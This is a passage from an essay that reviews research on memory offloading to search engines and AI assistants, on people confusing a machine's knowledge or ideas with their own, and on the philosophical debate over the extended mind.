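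These failures don't undermine the experiments on saving, because people could forget saved facts even if hard questions didn't make them think of Google. The saving effect has had some support since, though little for such a famous finding. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, gave 20 American middle-school pupils 30 statements, half labelled "Will Be Saved" and half "Will Be Erased". The pupils recalled about 25 percent of the statements they expected to lose and about 14 percent of those they expected to keep. As in 2011, telling participants to remember the statements made no significant difference. This agrees with the original result, but the sample was very small and the tests were one-tailed.

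Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they regarded the saving process as reliable. Transactive memory predicts this, because people who have lost files before have good reason to memorize what they save. An attempt to replicate the saving effect might therefore fail only because participants did not believe what the experimenter told them about the computer.

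The claim that people remember where a fact is stored better than the fact itself has weaker support. Nagam gave 22 pupils the same reminder for both, such as asking for the statement about lightning and for the folder it was in. They got 35.4 percent of the folders and 30.9 percent of the statements right, which is not a significant difference. There were only five possible folders, so guessing would have produced about 20 percent correct answers on location. The advantage for locations might therefore disappear on a fairer test.

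*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It combines 35 comparisons from 22 articles covering 30,889 participants. Gong and Yang call the overall effect moderate and break it down by type of outcome. The figures below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Type of outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
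|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Patterns of behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Confidence in one's own memory and intelligence | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Cognitive measurement | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Physiological measures, such as brain imaging | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

The effects in the last two rows could be zero. More importantly, no row measures how many facts people forget because they can look them up. The largest clear effect is on confidence, which may change regardless of what a person remembers. Gong and Yang's examples for the other rows include a study of whether having a smartphone nearby disrupts working memory and a comparison of reading on screens and on paper. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, so any one of them may be far from the average.

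Some of the meta-analysis's conclusions also go beyond its results. It states that the Google effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but it reports no analysis of either claim. It also concludes that North Americans are especially susceptible, based on a coefficient of −1.04. Positive numbers in the analysis mean a stronger Google effect, so a negative one would normally mean that North Americans were less susceptible than the comparison group. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that internet use is associated with some effect, but I would not use it to estimate how much anyone forgets.

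### What people gain by saving

Forgetting what a computer has saved can also be useful. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) had people study one file, then either save it or close it without saving, and then study another. People remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first. Storm and Stone call this saving-enhanced memory. They suggest that once people know a file is safe, its contents interfere less with what they learn next.

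Two further results support this explanation. Saving did not help when people had reason to think it was unreliable, or when the old file contained too little to interfere with remembering the new one. The first result matches Schooler and Storm's finding, so both the cost and the benefit of saving seem to depend on people trusting it. If Ruth gives her assistant her friend's address just before a meeting, she may forget the street but follow the meeting better. However, Storm and Stone tested people within minutes, so their results don't show that someone who saves everything will learn more over a year.

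Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff (2021) examined both the benefits and drawbacks of looking things up in three experiments, each with 172 people. Participants copied a pattern of coloured squares and could look back at the original. The less often they looked back, the more squares they had to hold in mind at once. When the researchers made looking back less convenient, people did it less and copied the patterns less well, but remembered them more accurately in a surprise test afterwards.

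The researchers then asked whether knowing about the memory test in advance would help. In the second experiment, looking back was still associated with poorer memory among people who expected the test. In the third, some participants had to look back as much as possible, and those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the memory loss. Offloading therefore doesn't make forgetting inevitable, because someone who wants to remember can use the effort saved on the task to study the material. But the second experiment suggests that people who are free to choose don't reliably do this, and in the 2011 experiment on saving, asking people to remember made no difference. A warning may work only when people have both spare capacity and a reason to use it.

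There is little sign that the internet has damaged people's memories in general. Kang and Malvaso (2024), in *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance*, analysed a British survey from 2011 and 2012 in which 36,542 people tried to remember a list of ten words. Daily internet users did better than people who never used it, by about half a standard deviation. Kang and Malvaso suggest that remembering where things are online may exercise memory. But the survey tested people only once, and the analysis allowed for age, education and income but not health, so the association could also arise because people whose memory is failing stop using the internet.

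### What people remember of what an AI told them

An AI assistant might affect memory more than a saved file does, because it also does much of the reading and summarizing that would have helped a person learn. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the longest test so far. The study randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to use either ChatGPT or no AI tools while they researched topics in AI for a ten-minute presentation, which they had two weeks to prepare. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 percent right, and the others got 68.5 percent.

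That gap is large enough to change a student's grade, but its cause is unclear. Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, and illustrates this with curves on which both groups start at 100 percent. That starting point is an assumption, because nobody tested the students when they finished preparing. ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at the same rate.

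The test may also have covered material that a student had not researched, because each student received one topic at random but the questions came from the whole set. If so, a student's score depended partly on what she picked up from other people's presentations. More than a quarter of the students never took the test, although about equal numbers dropped out of each group.

Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, found a smaller difference after a much shorter delay. They asked 60 adults in Quebec to write brief answers to 12 questions, such as one about environmental threats to sea turtles. Half used Google without its AI summaries. The other half used a chatbot running Phi-3, a small language model, and could check its answers online. About half an hour after writing their answers, the participants took a surprise memory test. The chatbot users got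 43.3 percent right and the Google users 50.6 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result does not prove that the two tools are equally good for memory. The chatbot users scored seven points lower, and the analysis included only 56 people. The researchers calculated that the results were only about two and a half times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which they describe as weak evidence. The data are compatible with a modest disadvantage for the chatbot.

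In the chatbot group, the 17 people who checked at least one answer online remembered more than the 10 who never did, 51.2 percent against 29.8 percent. Checking may not explain the difference, because participants chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more interested or more careful to begin with. The groups were also small. Marois and colleagues recommend an experiment in which some people are required to check, which would show whether checking protects memory.

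In *Learning by Chatting*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning at home for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. Participants also had to keep a diary, and most gave up or sent in entries too poor to use, which left 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17 and the Google group averaged 12.86.

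Mittal and colleagues write that ChatGPT users learned less on average, but the difference was not significant. Their p-value of .069 fits a one-tailed test. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about .14, meaning that if the tools were equally good, a gap at least this big in either direction would turn up about one time in seven.

Two individual questions did show significant differences. One asked people to interpret a nutrition label, which 95 percent of the Google group and 57 percent of the ChatGPT group got right. The other asked them to compare animal and plant proteins, which 57 percent of the Google group and 21 percent of the ChatGPT group got right. With so many questions, one or two might differ by chance, but the diaries suggest a plausible reason. ChatGPT users complained that they had not seen a real nutrition label and that the assistant assumed everyone ate meat. If that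 is right, they did worse more because they had never come across the material than because they had forgotten it.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared AI answers with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. According to Melumad's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), people who had used an AI system felt that they had learned less and put less effort into the advice. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and it contained fewer facts. Readers who did not know which tool the writers had used found it less helpful.

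These experiments control better than the others for differences in the information people read. In one, Melumad and Yun made sure the AI answers and the search results contained the same facts, and people who read the AI answers still wrote worse advice. Differences in content therefore can't be the whole explanation.

But Melumad describes no test of what people could remember later. People may have written short advice because they had little to say, or because they didn't feel like saying more. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, a report on the psychology news site PsyPost, notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. They might have tried harder if they had been advising a real friend.

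Other research is more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 in which language model use tended to go with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. These findings do not necessarily conflict with Barcaui's result, because students may use AI in many ways, including to test themselves, and a student who does better in a course may not remember the material six weeks later. Overall, the comparisons with web search and other study methods lean towards worse learning when people let an AI system gather and summarize the material, but only Barcaui found a clear difference on a delayed memory test.

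### Time, effort or expected access?

People might remember less after using an AI assistant for at least three reasons. They may spend less time on the material, put less effort into it, or expect to be able to ask again. Wegner's theory predicts only the last of these. If students remember less because they studied for half as long, we don't need a theory of shared memory to explain it.

Study time probably explains part of Barcaui's result. Students who used ChatGPT said they spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale but remained significant. The adjustment is weak, though, because the groups' study times overlapped so little that it depends heavily on the few students who studied for similar lengths of time. The test statistic for study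 time is also less than half of what the reported averages and spreads imply, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

In the experiment by Marois and colleagues, chatbot users took 208 seconds per question and Google users took 242, but the difference was not significant. Perhaps their memory scores were similar because they spent similar time on the questions. However, the two studies also differed in the task, the AI model and the delay before the test, so we can't attribute the contrast to time alone.

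The argument from effort relies on what the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call desirable difficulties. These are challenges that slow learning but make it last, such as trying to recall an answer before looking at it. An assistant that explains everything at once may remove them. The difficulty has to involve the material itself, so a student who spends ten minutes trying to open a broken web page about sea turtles learns nothing about them from the effort.

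Chatbot users in the same experiment reported less effort than Google users (2.2 against 2.8 on a five-point scale) but did not remember significantly less. How people used the tool seemed to matter more than which tool they used. In both groups, those who pasted in more of their answers unchanged tended to remember less. Even Google users did this for about half of the questions on average, so the experiment did not really compare passive chatbot users with active searchers, which may be why the scores were close.

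Marois and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ju (2023), who asked people to read an article and summarize it. People who had AI help with writing the summary gave 25.1 percent fewer correct answers about the article than people who worked alone. Those who used AI only to guide their reading gave 12 percent fewer. This fits the idea that people remember less when they hand over more of the thinking, but the groups that used AI also tended to finish sooner, and the shorter time could explain some of the difference.

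Experimenters can vary expected access without changing anything else. In the 2011 experiment on saving, everyone read and typed the same statements, and only their beliefs about whether the computer would save them differed. None of the AI studies did this. They compared an assistant with other sources, such as textbooks and Google, and people in both groups could have looked the information up again. Transactive memory therefore gives little reason to expect a difference between the groups, unless people think an assistant is easier to go back to. They might, particularly if it keeps their old conversations, but none of these researchers measured that belief.

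The theory also predicts that people will remember where to find a fact, but with an AI assistant there is almost nothing to remember. Sparrow's students had to remember which of six folders held the fact about the ostrich, while Ruth only has to remember to ask the assistant, whatever the subject. If she had read about Suez on a museum's website, remembering the site would also have helped her judge how far to trust the date.

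A better test would give everyone the same AI answer and the same time to read it, then tell half of them that the conversation would stay in their history and the other half that it would disappear. If people who expected to keep the conversation remembered less of the answer, that would be good evidence for transactive memory.

The remedy depends on why a student forgets. If she forgets because she expects to be able to ask the assistant again, she might remember more if she knew she would have to sit an exam without it. If she forgets because the assistant did the work for her, knowing about the exam will help only if it changes how she studies, for instance by leading her to attempt an answer before she asks for one.

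## Do people mistake the machine's knowledge for their own?

A person who forgets what an assistant told her can ask again, as long as she knows she has forgotten. David no longer remembers the terms of the boiler warranty, but this does no harm because he knows that Helen has them. If he came to think he knew the terms himself, he would stop asking her and might tell an engineer something false. A directory therefore works only if people can clearly tell what they know from what they only know where to find.

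In *One with the Cloud*, a doctoral dissertation that Wegner supervised, Ward (2013) argued that the effort of searching used to make clear to people which knowledge was their own and which came from elsewhere. Someone who asked a friend had to find her and wait while she tried to remember, and someone who needed a book had to go to the library. A search engine can return an answer before the searcher has finished trying to remember it, so she never finds out whether she would have remembered it herself.

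Ward combined this with two older findings. People often have a "feeling of knowing" about facts they can't recall, and once they see an answer, they tend to believe they knew it all along. Suppose Ruth has a vague sense that she knows when the Suez crisis began. She looks it up, sees 1956, and recognizes the date. It may seem to her that she would have remembered it in another moment, but she looked it up without taking that time.

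### Search engines and self-rated knowledge

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested for this kind of confusion in nine experiments. In the basic design, half of the participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while the other half did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. People who had searched rated themselves higher. The researchers concluded that searchers had counted information on the internet as knowledge in their own heads.

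Further experiments tested simpler explanations. Searchers rated themselves higher than people who read the same text without searching for it, so the effect wasn't just due to reading. To check whether people were rating how well they could explain things with the internet at hand, the researchers showed them pictures of brains with different amounts of activity and asked which looked most like their own brain while explaining. Searchers chose more active brains. Searching didn't raise people's ratings on questions about their own lives, which the internet can't answer, so it hadn't simply made them feel better about everything. The effect appeared even when searches had turned up nothing useful, but not when people simply followed a link to the right page.

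Fisher's participants only rated their knowledge. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, also gave people tests, in eight experiments with 1,917 participants. Sanchez (2022) describes these experiments in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google. Google users got more right, but they also reported more confidence in their own memories. In later experiments, Google users predicted that they would do better on a second test, to be taken without Google. When they took that test, they did no better than the others.

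Sanchez does not say how large these effects were. In an early pilot study of 66 people for Ward's dissertation, those who had used Google averaged 3.67 on a five-point scale of confidence in their memory, compared with 2.95 for those who had not. In a separate sample of 362 people, how often they used the internet was unrelated to how they rated their minds. So the boost in confidence is probably a short-lived effect of having just searched.

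Doing well on a quiz might make people feel clever, even if the answers came from somewhere else. To test this, Ward told some people who had taken the quiz without Google that they had answered eight out of ten questions correctly. Those who believed it became about as confident as the Google users, which suggests that the Google users had treated their scores as a measure of their own ability.

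Two changes to the way people searched reduced or removed the effect. People who had to write down their own answers before using Google were less confident than ordinary Google users. And when Google took 25 seconds to show its results, people were no more confident than those who worked without it. In both cases they still had Google's answers, but they also had a chance to notice what they didn't know. Irritation at the wait might have lowered confidence, but it would hardly explain the result for written answers.

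The difficulty of the questions also mattered. The Psychologist reports that after moderately difficult questions, Google users rated their own intelligence and memory higher than people who had worked alone rated theirs. Using Google made no difference to these ratings after easy questions, which most people could presumably answer without it. This fits Ward's explanation, because a person can easily believe she almost answered a moderately difficult question.

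In the last experiment, people answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether each answer had come from their own knowledge or the internet. Google users misidentified the source more often, and they more often claimed online answers as their own. McCombs School of Business' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* notes that both tools supplied the same answers and suggests that Wikipedia's extra context reminded people where they had found them. But Wikipedia users also had a direct link to the relevant page, and Fisher's results suggest that skipping the search alone could have made a difference.

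Other researchers have had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated Fisher's effect, but found that people who only saw a list of search results with previews were as confident as those who had searched. Familiarity with the material may therefore matter more than the act of searching. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that people were more confident in their own knowledge when answers were easier to retrieve. Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, found only qualified support for a similar idea in three studies.

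In a conference poster, *Online Search Begets Online Search*, Bittner and Storm (2021) found that people who searched once became more likely to search again, but found no conclusive evidence that searching changed how they judged their own knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that the effect appears reliably in every setting, though an inconclusive result isn't evidence that there is no effect. The effect itself has decent support, but its size and cause are less clear.

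### Who had the idea?

People who write with an AI assistant mix its ideas and sentences with their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how well people can later tell these apart. The researchers asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone worked with the chatbot on both steps, on only the ideas, on only the sentences, and on neither.

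About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than a tenth of participants had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work. The table gives a statistical model's estimates of how often people named each source correctly. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

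| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they claimed the idea as their own about 62 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. When AI had written up people's own ideas, they credited AI with the idea about 36 percent of the time.

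Zindulka and colleagues explain these mistakes with the source monitoring framework, which holds that people work out where a memory came from using qualities such as how detailed it is and whether it involves any effort of their own. Someone who puts an AI's idea into her own words has to think about it, and a week later she may take her memory of that thinking as a sign that the idea was hers.

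The design of the test probably made the sources of mixed work even harder to identify. It showed people their sentences but not the original ideas, so anyone who had forgotten where an idea came from had to judge by the sentence. Assuming that both came from the same source would give the right answer for work done entirely alone or entirely with AI, but the wrong answer for mixed work. The fairly high scores for work done entirely with AI are therefore weak evidence that people remembered it well. They recognized this work only about 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for work done alone. A second model, designed to separate memory from guessing, suggests that people remembered the source of only 39 percent of the ideas and 62 percent of the sentences they recognized.

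Many participants said they used writing style as a clue. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because people generally do little better than chance at identifying AI-written text. But recognizing one's own writing is presumably easier than telling whether a stranger or a machine wrote something.

The way people entered AI ideas may also have lowered the 37.7 percent figure somewhat, but it's unlikely to account for most of the gap. They had to paste the ideas from the chatbot and could then edit them only by deleting words. A participant who thought of something herself during an AI task could enter it only by getting the chatbot to write it first. If she correctly remembered it as her own a week later, the experiment would have counted her answer as wrong.

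When participants had written about an AI idea themselves, their average confidence about its source was 80 out of 100, only five points lower than for work done entirely alone, although they were correct far less often. They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Someone who has to declare which ideas in a report came from AI therefore can't avoid mistakes by relying only on the memories she feels sure of.

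### Misjudging the result and claiming authorship

People can also misjudge how well they have done with an AI system, even if they remember exactly what it contributed. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about three points above a normative baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study had 452 participants. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, but this pattern shrank or disappeared among people who used AI.

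*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that people mistake the machine's knowledge for their own because they normally judge their ability partly by what they produce. This works well enough when they work alone. With AI, a novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's, although part of the competence is in the system. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realize. A fluent first answer may give them little reason to continue.

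This is evidence that people were overconfident, but not necessarily that they mistook the AI's knowledge for their own. Participants estimated how many problems they had solved with AI, so someone who trusted the AI too much would have guessed too high even if she knew that every answer came from it. People also tend to overrate themselves without AI, so we can't attribute the whole four-point error to the tool.

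Claiming authorship is a separate question. In two studies with 30 and 96 people, reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), users did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they did not publicly declare that AI had written it either. Making the text more personal did not change this, although people felt more ownership when they had more influence over its content.

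Draxler's participants privately felt that the text wasn't theirs, so they did not seem confused about who had written it. They may have thought that AI didn't need a credit, much as people sign greetings cards without naming whoever wrote the verse. Some people leave AI out because they have forgotten its part, as in Zindulka's experiment, and others because they don't think they need to mention it. A university that asks students to declare their use of AI might help those who forget by having them keep a record as they work, but it would need a clear rule for those who see no need to mention it.

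In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who learned from AI summaries felt that they had learned less than people who used web search. This doesn't rule out that AI inflates people's sense of their own knowledge, because Melumad and Yun compared AI with search, whereas Fisher and Ward mostly compared people who searched with people who didn't. AI users could feel less knowledgeable than searchers and still feel more knowledgeable than people who had used neither. The researchers also asked different questions. A person may correctly say that she learned little about gardening from a summary, yet overestimate how well she could explain something else.

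### Does a conversation mark the source more clearly?

Some features of AI assistants may help people distinguish the machine's knowledge from their own. Ruth types her question to an assistant with a name, and the reply addresses her as a separate person. The conversation history also shows who wrote what. Some assistants take a while to answer difficult questions, and if Ward's result for slow search also holds for assistants, the wait might remind Ruth that she doesn't know the answer.

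But people also mistake other people's ideas for their own, even though another person is about as distinct as a source can be. Zindulka and colleagues cite research on brainstorming in which people unknowingly claimed someone else's ideas, and in their own experiment the chatbot had a separate panel on the screen. A clear boundary during the conversation may not help much a week later, when a person has only a sentence and no record of how she wrote it.

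Familiarity with a tool could make this confusion more likely. In another experiment from Ward's dissertation, 68 people answered 60 trivia questions, half on their own and half with a search engine. Some used Google and others used Lycos, which none of them preferred, although both displayed the correct answers near the top of their results. The Google users claimed answers they had looked up as their own more often than the Lycos users did. The difference was only just significant, and Ward had excluded 12 of the original 80 participants for not following instructions. If the result is sound, Ruth may be more likely to confuse an assistant's knowledge with her own after a year of daily use than on her first evening with it.

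The way assistants write may also matter. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) suggests that they put information into fluent language that resembles the user's own reasoning, so she may mistake a clear answer for her own clear understanding. This is a hypothesis from a conceptual paper that reports no data of its own. Links to sources might help, but people may easily ignore them. In an experiment Melumad describes, people who received an AI summary with web links were not motivated to look deeper into the original pages.

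None of these experiments gave people the same facts through both a conversation and a search, then asked them where each fact had come from. There is no good reason yet to assume that talking to an assistant protects people from this confusion.

### Is an inflated self-rating a mistake?

On the embedded view, the internet helped Ward's participants but remained outside their minds, so those who rated their memories more highly after using it were mistaking its knowledge for their own.

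A defender of the extended mind can say that people who include the machine's knowledge when they rate their own are rating the right thing. If a search engine or an assistant can be part of the system that remembers, then a person who has just used one is well placed to judge what that system can do. In the same way, we accept that a person who wears glasses can say she sees well.

This defence works best for vague questions, such as "How good is your memory?", and explains the differences between groups less well. Fisher's participants took part online, so those who hadn't searched also had the internet within reach. If everyone was rating themselves together with their tools, the two groups should have given similar ratings. People who followed a link were reminded of the internet just as searchers were, yet their ratings didn't rise. This counts against the reply that people who hadn't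 searched underrated themselves because nothing had reminded them of the internet. In Ward's dissertation, people also rated whether they had a better memory than most people. Most people have Google too, so counting it as part of your memory wouldn't by itself justify a higher rating.

The defender can explain the slow version of Google more easily. A person with a slow tool is worse at answering questions than a person with a fast one, so it would be reasonable for her to rate herself lower.

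The two readings differ most clearly in what they predict when someone loses the tool. Both predict that she will perform worse. But if her high self-rating is a mistake about what is in her own head, it should last until she fails at something. If it is an accurate rating of her and the tool together, she should lower it as soon as she knows she will have to work without the tool, just as someone who takes off her glasses doesn't expect to read small print.

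Ward's results fit the first prediction. Participants knew that they could not use Google on the second test, yet those who had used it on the first still predicted higher scores for themselves than the others did. They were wrong on either reading. This does not refute the extended mind, because a person can be mistaken about which part of her mind an ability depends on, whether that part is inside her head or outside it. If Otto overestimated how well he would manage without his notebook, that alone would not show that the notebook was never part of his mind.

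The extended mind view doesn't make Fernandes's participants right either, because they were estimating how well they had done together with the AI, and they had done worse than they thought.

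## When is something outside the head part of a person's mind?

Otto would be worse off without his notebook, but the claim that it is part of his mind is much stronger. Clark and Chalmers did not believe it equally, and a note to their paper explains that they are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first. They argue in two stages, first about mental processes, such as working out whether a shape fits a gap, and then about beliefs.

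### From Tetris to Otto

In the video game Tetris, shapes fall and the player has to turn each one to fit a gap below. She can turn it in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape would fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, because the player changes something in the world to make her thinking easier.

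Now suppose a future player has a brain implant that turns shapes exactly as the game does. Most people would probably count the implant's processing as part of her thinking. The button sets off the same computation, except that some of it happens in a computer on the desk. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the two cases differently. Under their more general parity principle, we should in effect judge a process as if we did not know where it took place. The principle does not define what makes a process cognitive, and much of the later dispute is about that.

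Clark and Chalmers answer two objections. The first is that consciousness seems to stay in the head. They accept that it may, but point out that much of cognition, such as retrieving a memory, is unconscious. The second is that a person's real mental resources are those she carries everywhere. They reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when she needs it. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can rely on it, and even the brain isn't always fully available, since it loses some of its abilities during sleep or drunkenness.

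Someone could accept all this and still think that beliefs are in the head, so the second stage of the argument is about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before the address came to mind. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, in contrast to an occurrent belief, which a person is thinking about at the moment. Otto hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he too believed the museum was there before he looked it up.

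Clark and Chalmers find it needlessly complicated to say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because we would then have to mention the notebook when explaining almost everything he does. We explain Inga's walk without mentioning her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there instead. They say that the two men have different beliefs about where the museum is, so those beliefs can't be entirely in their heads. But a sceptic can reply that both men have the same belief, that the museum is at the address in the notebook, and that only the notebooks differ. The example therefore illustrates the thesis but gives a sceptic little reason to accept it.

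A tourist who looks up the museum once in a guidebook doesn't have a standing belief about its address. To explain the difference, Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

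Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition is that the person consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. They are unsure whether this condition is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs subliminally. They also accept that there will be borderline cases. For example, if someone sometimes answers "I don't know" without opening her personal organizer, it is less clear that she believes what is in it.

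### The argument in steps

We can set out the argument about Otto in five steps:

1. A state is a standing belief because of what it does: it keeps information available and, together with a person's desires, guides her actions.
2. Inga's memory of the address does this, so she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before she recalls it.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same for him, in every respect that matters for belief.
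4. Whether something is inside or outside the skin does not in itself determine whether it can be part of a belief.
5. Therefore, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up, and the entry in his notebook is part of that belief.

Step 1 is a version of functionalism. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, explains this as the view that a mental state's type depends on how it functions, whatever its internal makeup. Similarly, a mousetrap can be made of wood or plastic as long as it catches mice. The view appeals to many philosophers because it allows creatures with brains very different from ours, or with no brains, to have beliefs.

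The conclusion depends on step 1. If a belief had to be a particular kind of brain state, the notebook could do the same job as Inga's memory without containing any beliefs, just as a wooden leg can do the job of a leg without being flesh. Step 4 also follows from step 1, unless being in the head is part of the job. Wheeler says that most people in the debate link the extended mind to functionalism in some way. *The What And Where Of Mental States* questions whether the parity argument requires functionalism. Perhaps the Tetris case can rely on our intuitions about implants, but it is hard to see how the Otto case could work without step 1 or something very similar.

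Most critics attack step 3, and Clark and Chalmers anticipate several of their objections. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but a belief can persist while it's unavailable, as Inga's beliefs do when she's asleep. He takes longer to find the address, but so would a friend with a slow memory, who would still have the belief. Otto also has to look at a page, but the cyborg in the *Terminator* films sees what it remembers on a display, and this still counts as memory.

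These replies are persuasive if belief requires only that information be available to guide action. But functionalism alone doesn't determine how detailed the description of a mental state's role should be. A broad description could include both Otto's notebook and Inga's memory, while a detailed one might include only human memory.

### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of a person's mind from its close connection to that mind. They joke that Clark, if asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, would answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." A close connection isn't enough to make one thing part of another. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely connected to the muscle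 but are not part of it.

Adams and Aizawa think we first need to know what makes a process cognitive, which they call the "mark of the cognitive". They admit that psychologists have no established theory of this, but they propose two requirements. The first is non-derived content. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers follow a convention, while thoughts, they argue, have meaning without one. The second is that the process must work the way cognitive processes do, and as far as we know, only processes in the brain work like that. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they don't rule out minds that extend beyond the head, but they say nobody has shown that any exist now.

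In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies by replacing the pencil in the joke with a neuron in V4, a brain area involved in vision. When a monkey sees a spiral, none of its V4 neurons thinks that there is a spiral, but they are part of the system that sees it. So the fact that a pencil can't think doesn't show that it can't be part of a system that does. The conditions that Otto's notebook has to meet specify what kind of connection makes something part of such a system. Clark adds that even a theory of what can belong to a mind would have to explain whose mind a particular part belongs to, and it is hard to see how it could do so without appealing to connections.

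Clark and Chalmers have a good reply to the charge of fallacy. They argue that a certain kind of connection, not just any close one, lets the notebook do what a belief does. If functionalism is true, that could be enough to make the notebook part of the mind.

The objection about meaning is harder to settle. Clark points out that people can reason about sets by imagining overlapping circles, even though what the overlap means is a convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how people came to have such images, but not what gives the images their meaning now. Nobody could have pictured a car before there were cars, but a mental picture of a car doesn't depend on a convention for its meaning. They also accept that some parts of a cognitive state may have no meaning of their own. This helps Clark, because Otto's brain presumably supplies plenty of non-derived meaning. The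 notebook fails their test on its own, but Otto and his notebook together might pass, so the question is again whether they count as one system.

A review of *Extended Epistemology* describes Aizawa's thought experiment about a student called Otis, who uses notecards to score 92 in an exam. When his professor challenges him, he replies that the cards meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions and are no different from the calculators everyone was allowed to use. She fails him anyway. Aizawa thinks cases like this call for a stricter account of cognitive abilities, but they may only call for exam rules. The professor can test what students know without notes, whether or not their notes are part of their minds.

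### Is a notebook enough like memory?

The embedded view lets us acknowledge all the ways Otto's notebook helps him without counting it as part of his mind. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of a man looking for his best friend in an otherwise empty room. He doesn't need a detailed mental map of the room, because he can just look for signs of life. The room makes his task easier, but we don't have to count it as part of his mind. Rupert also warns against assuming that anything we must study to understand thinking is part of thinking. Historians need to study the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but the economy was not part of the invasion.

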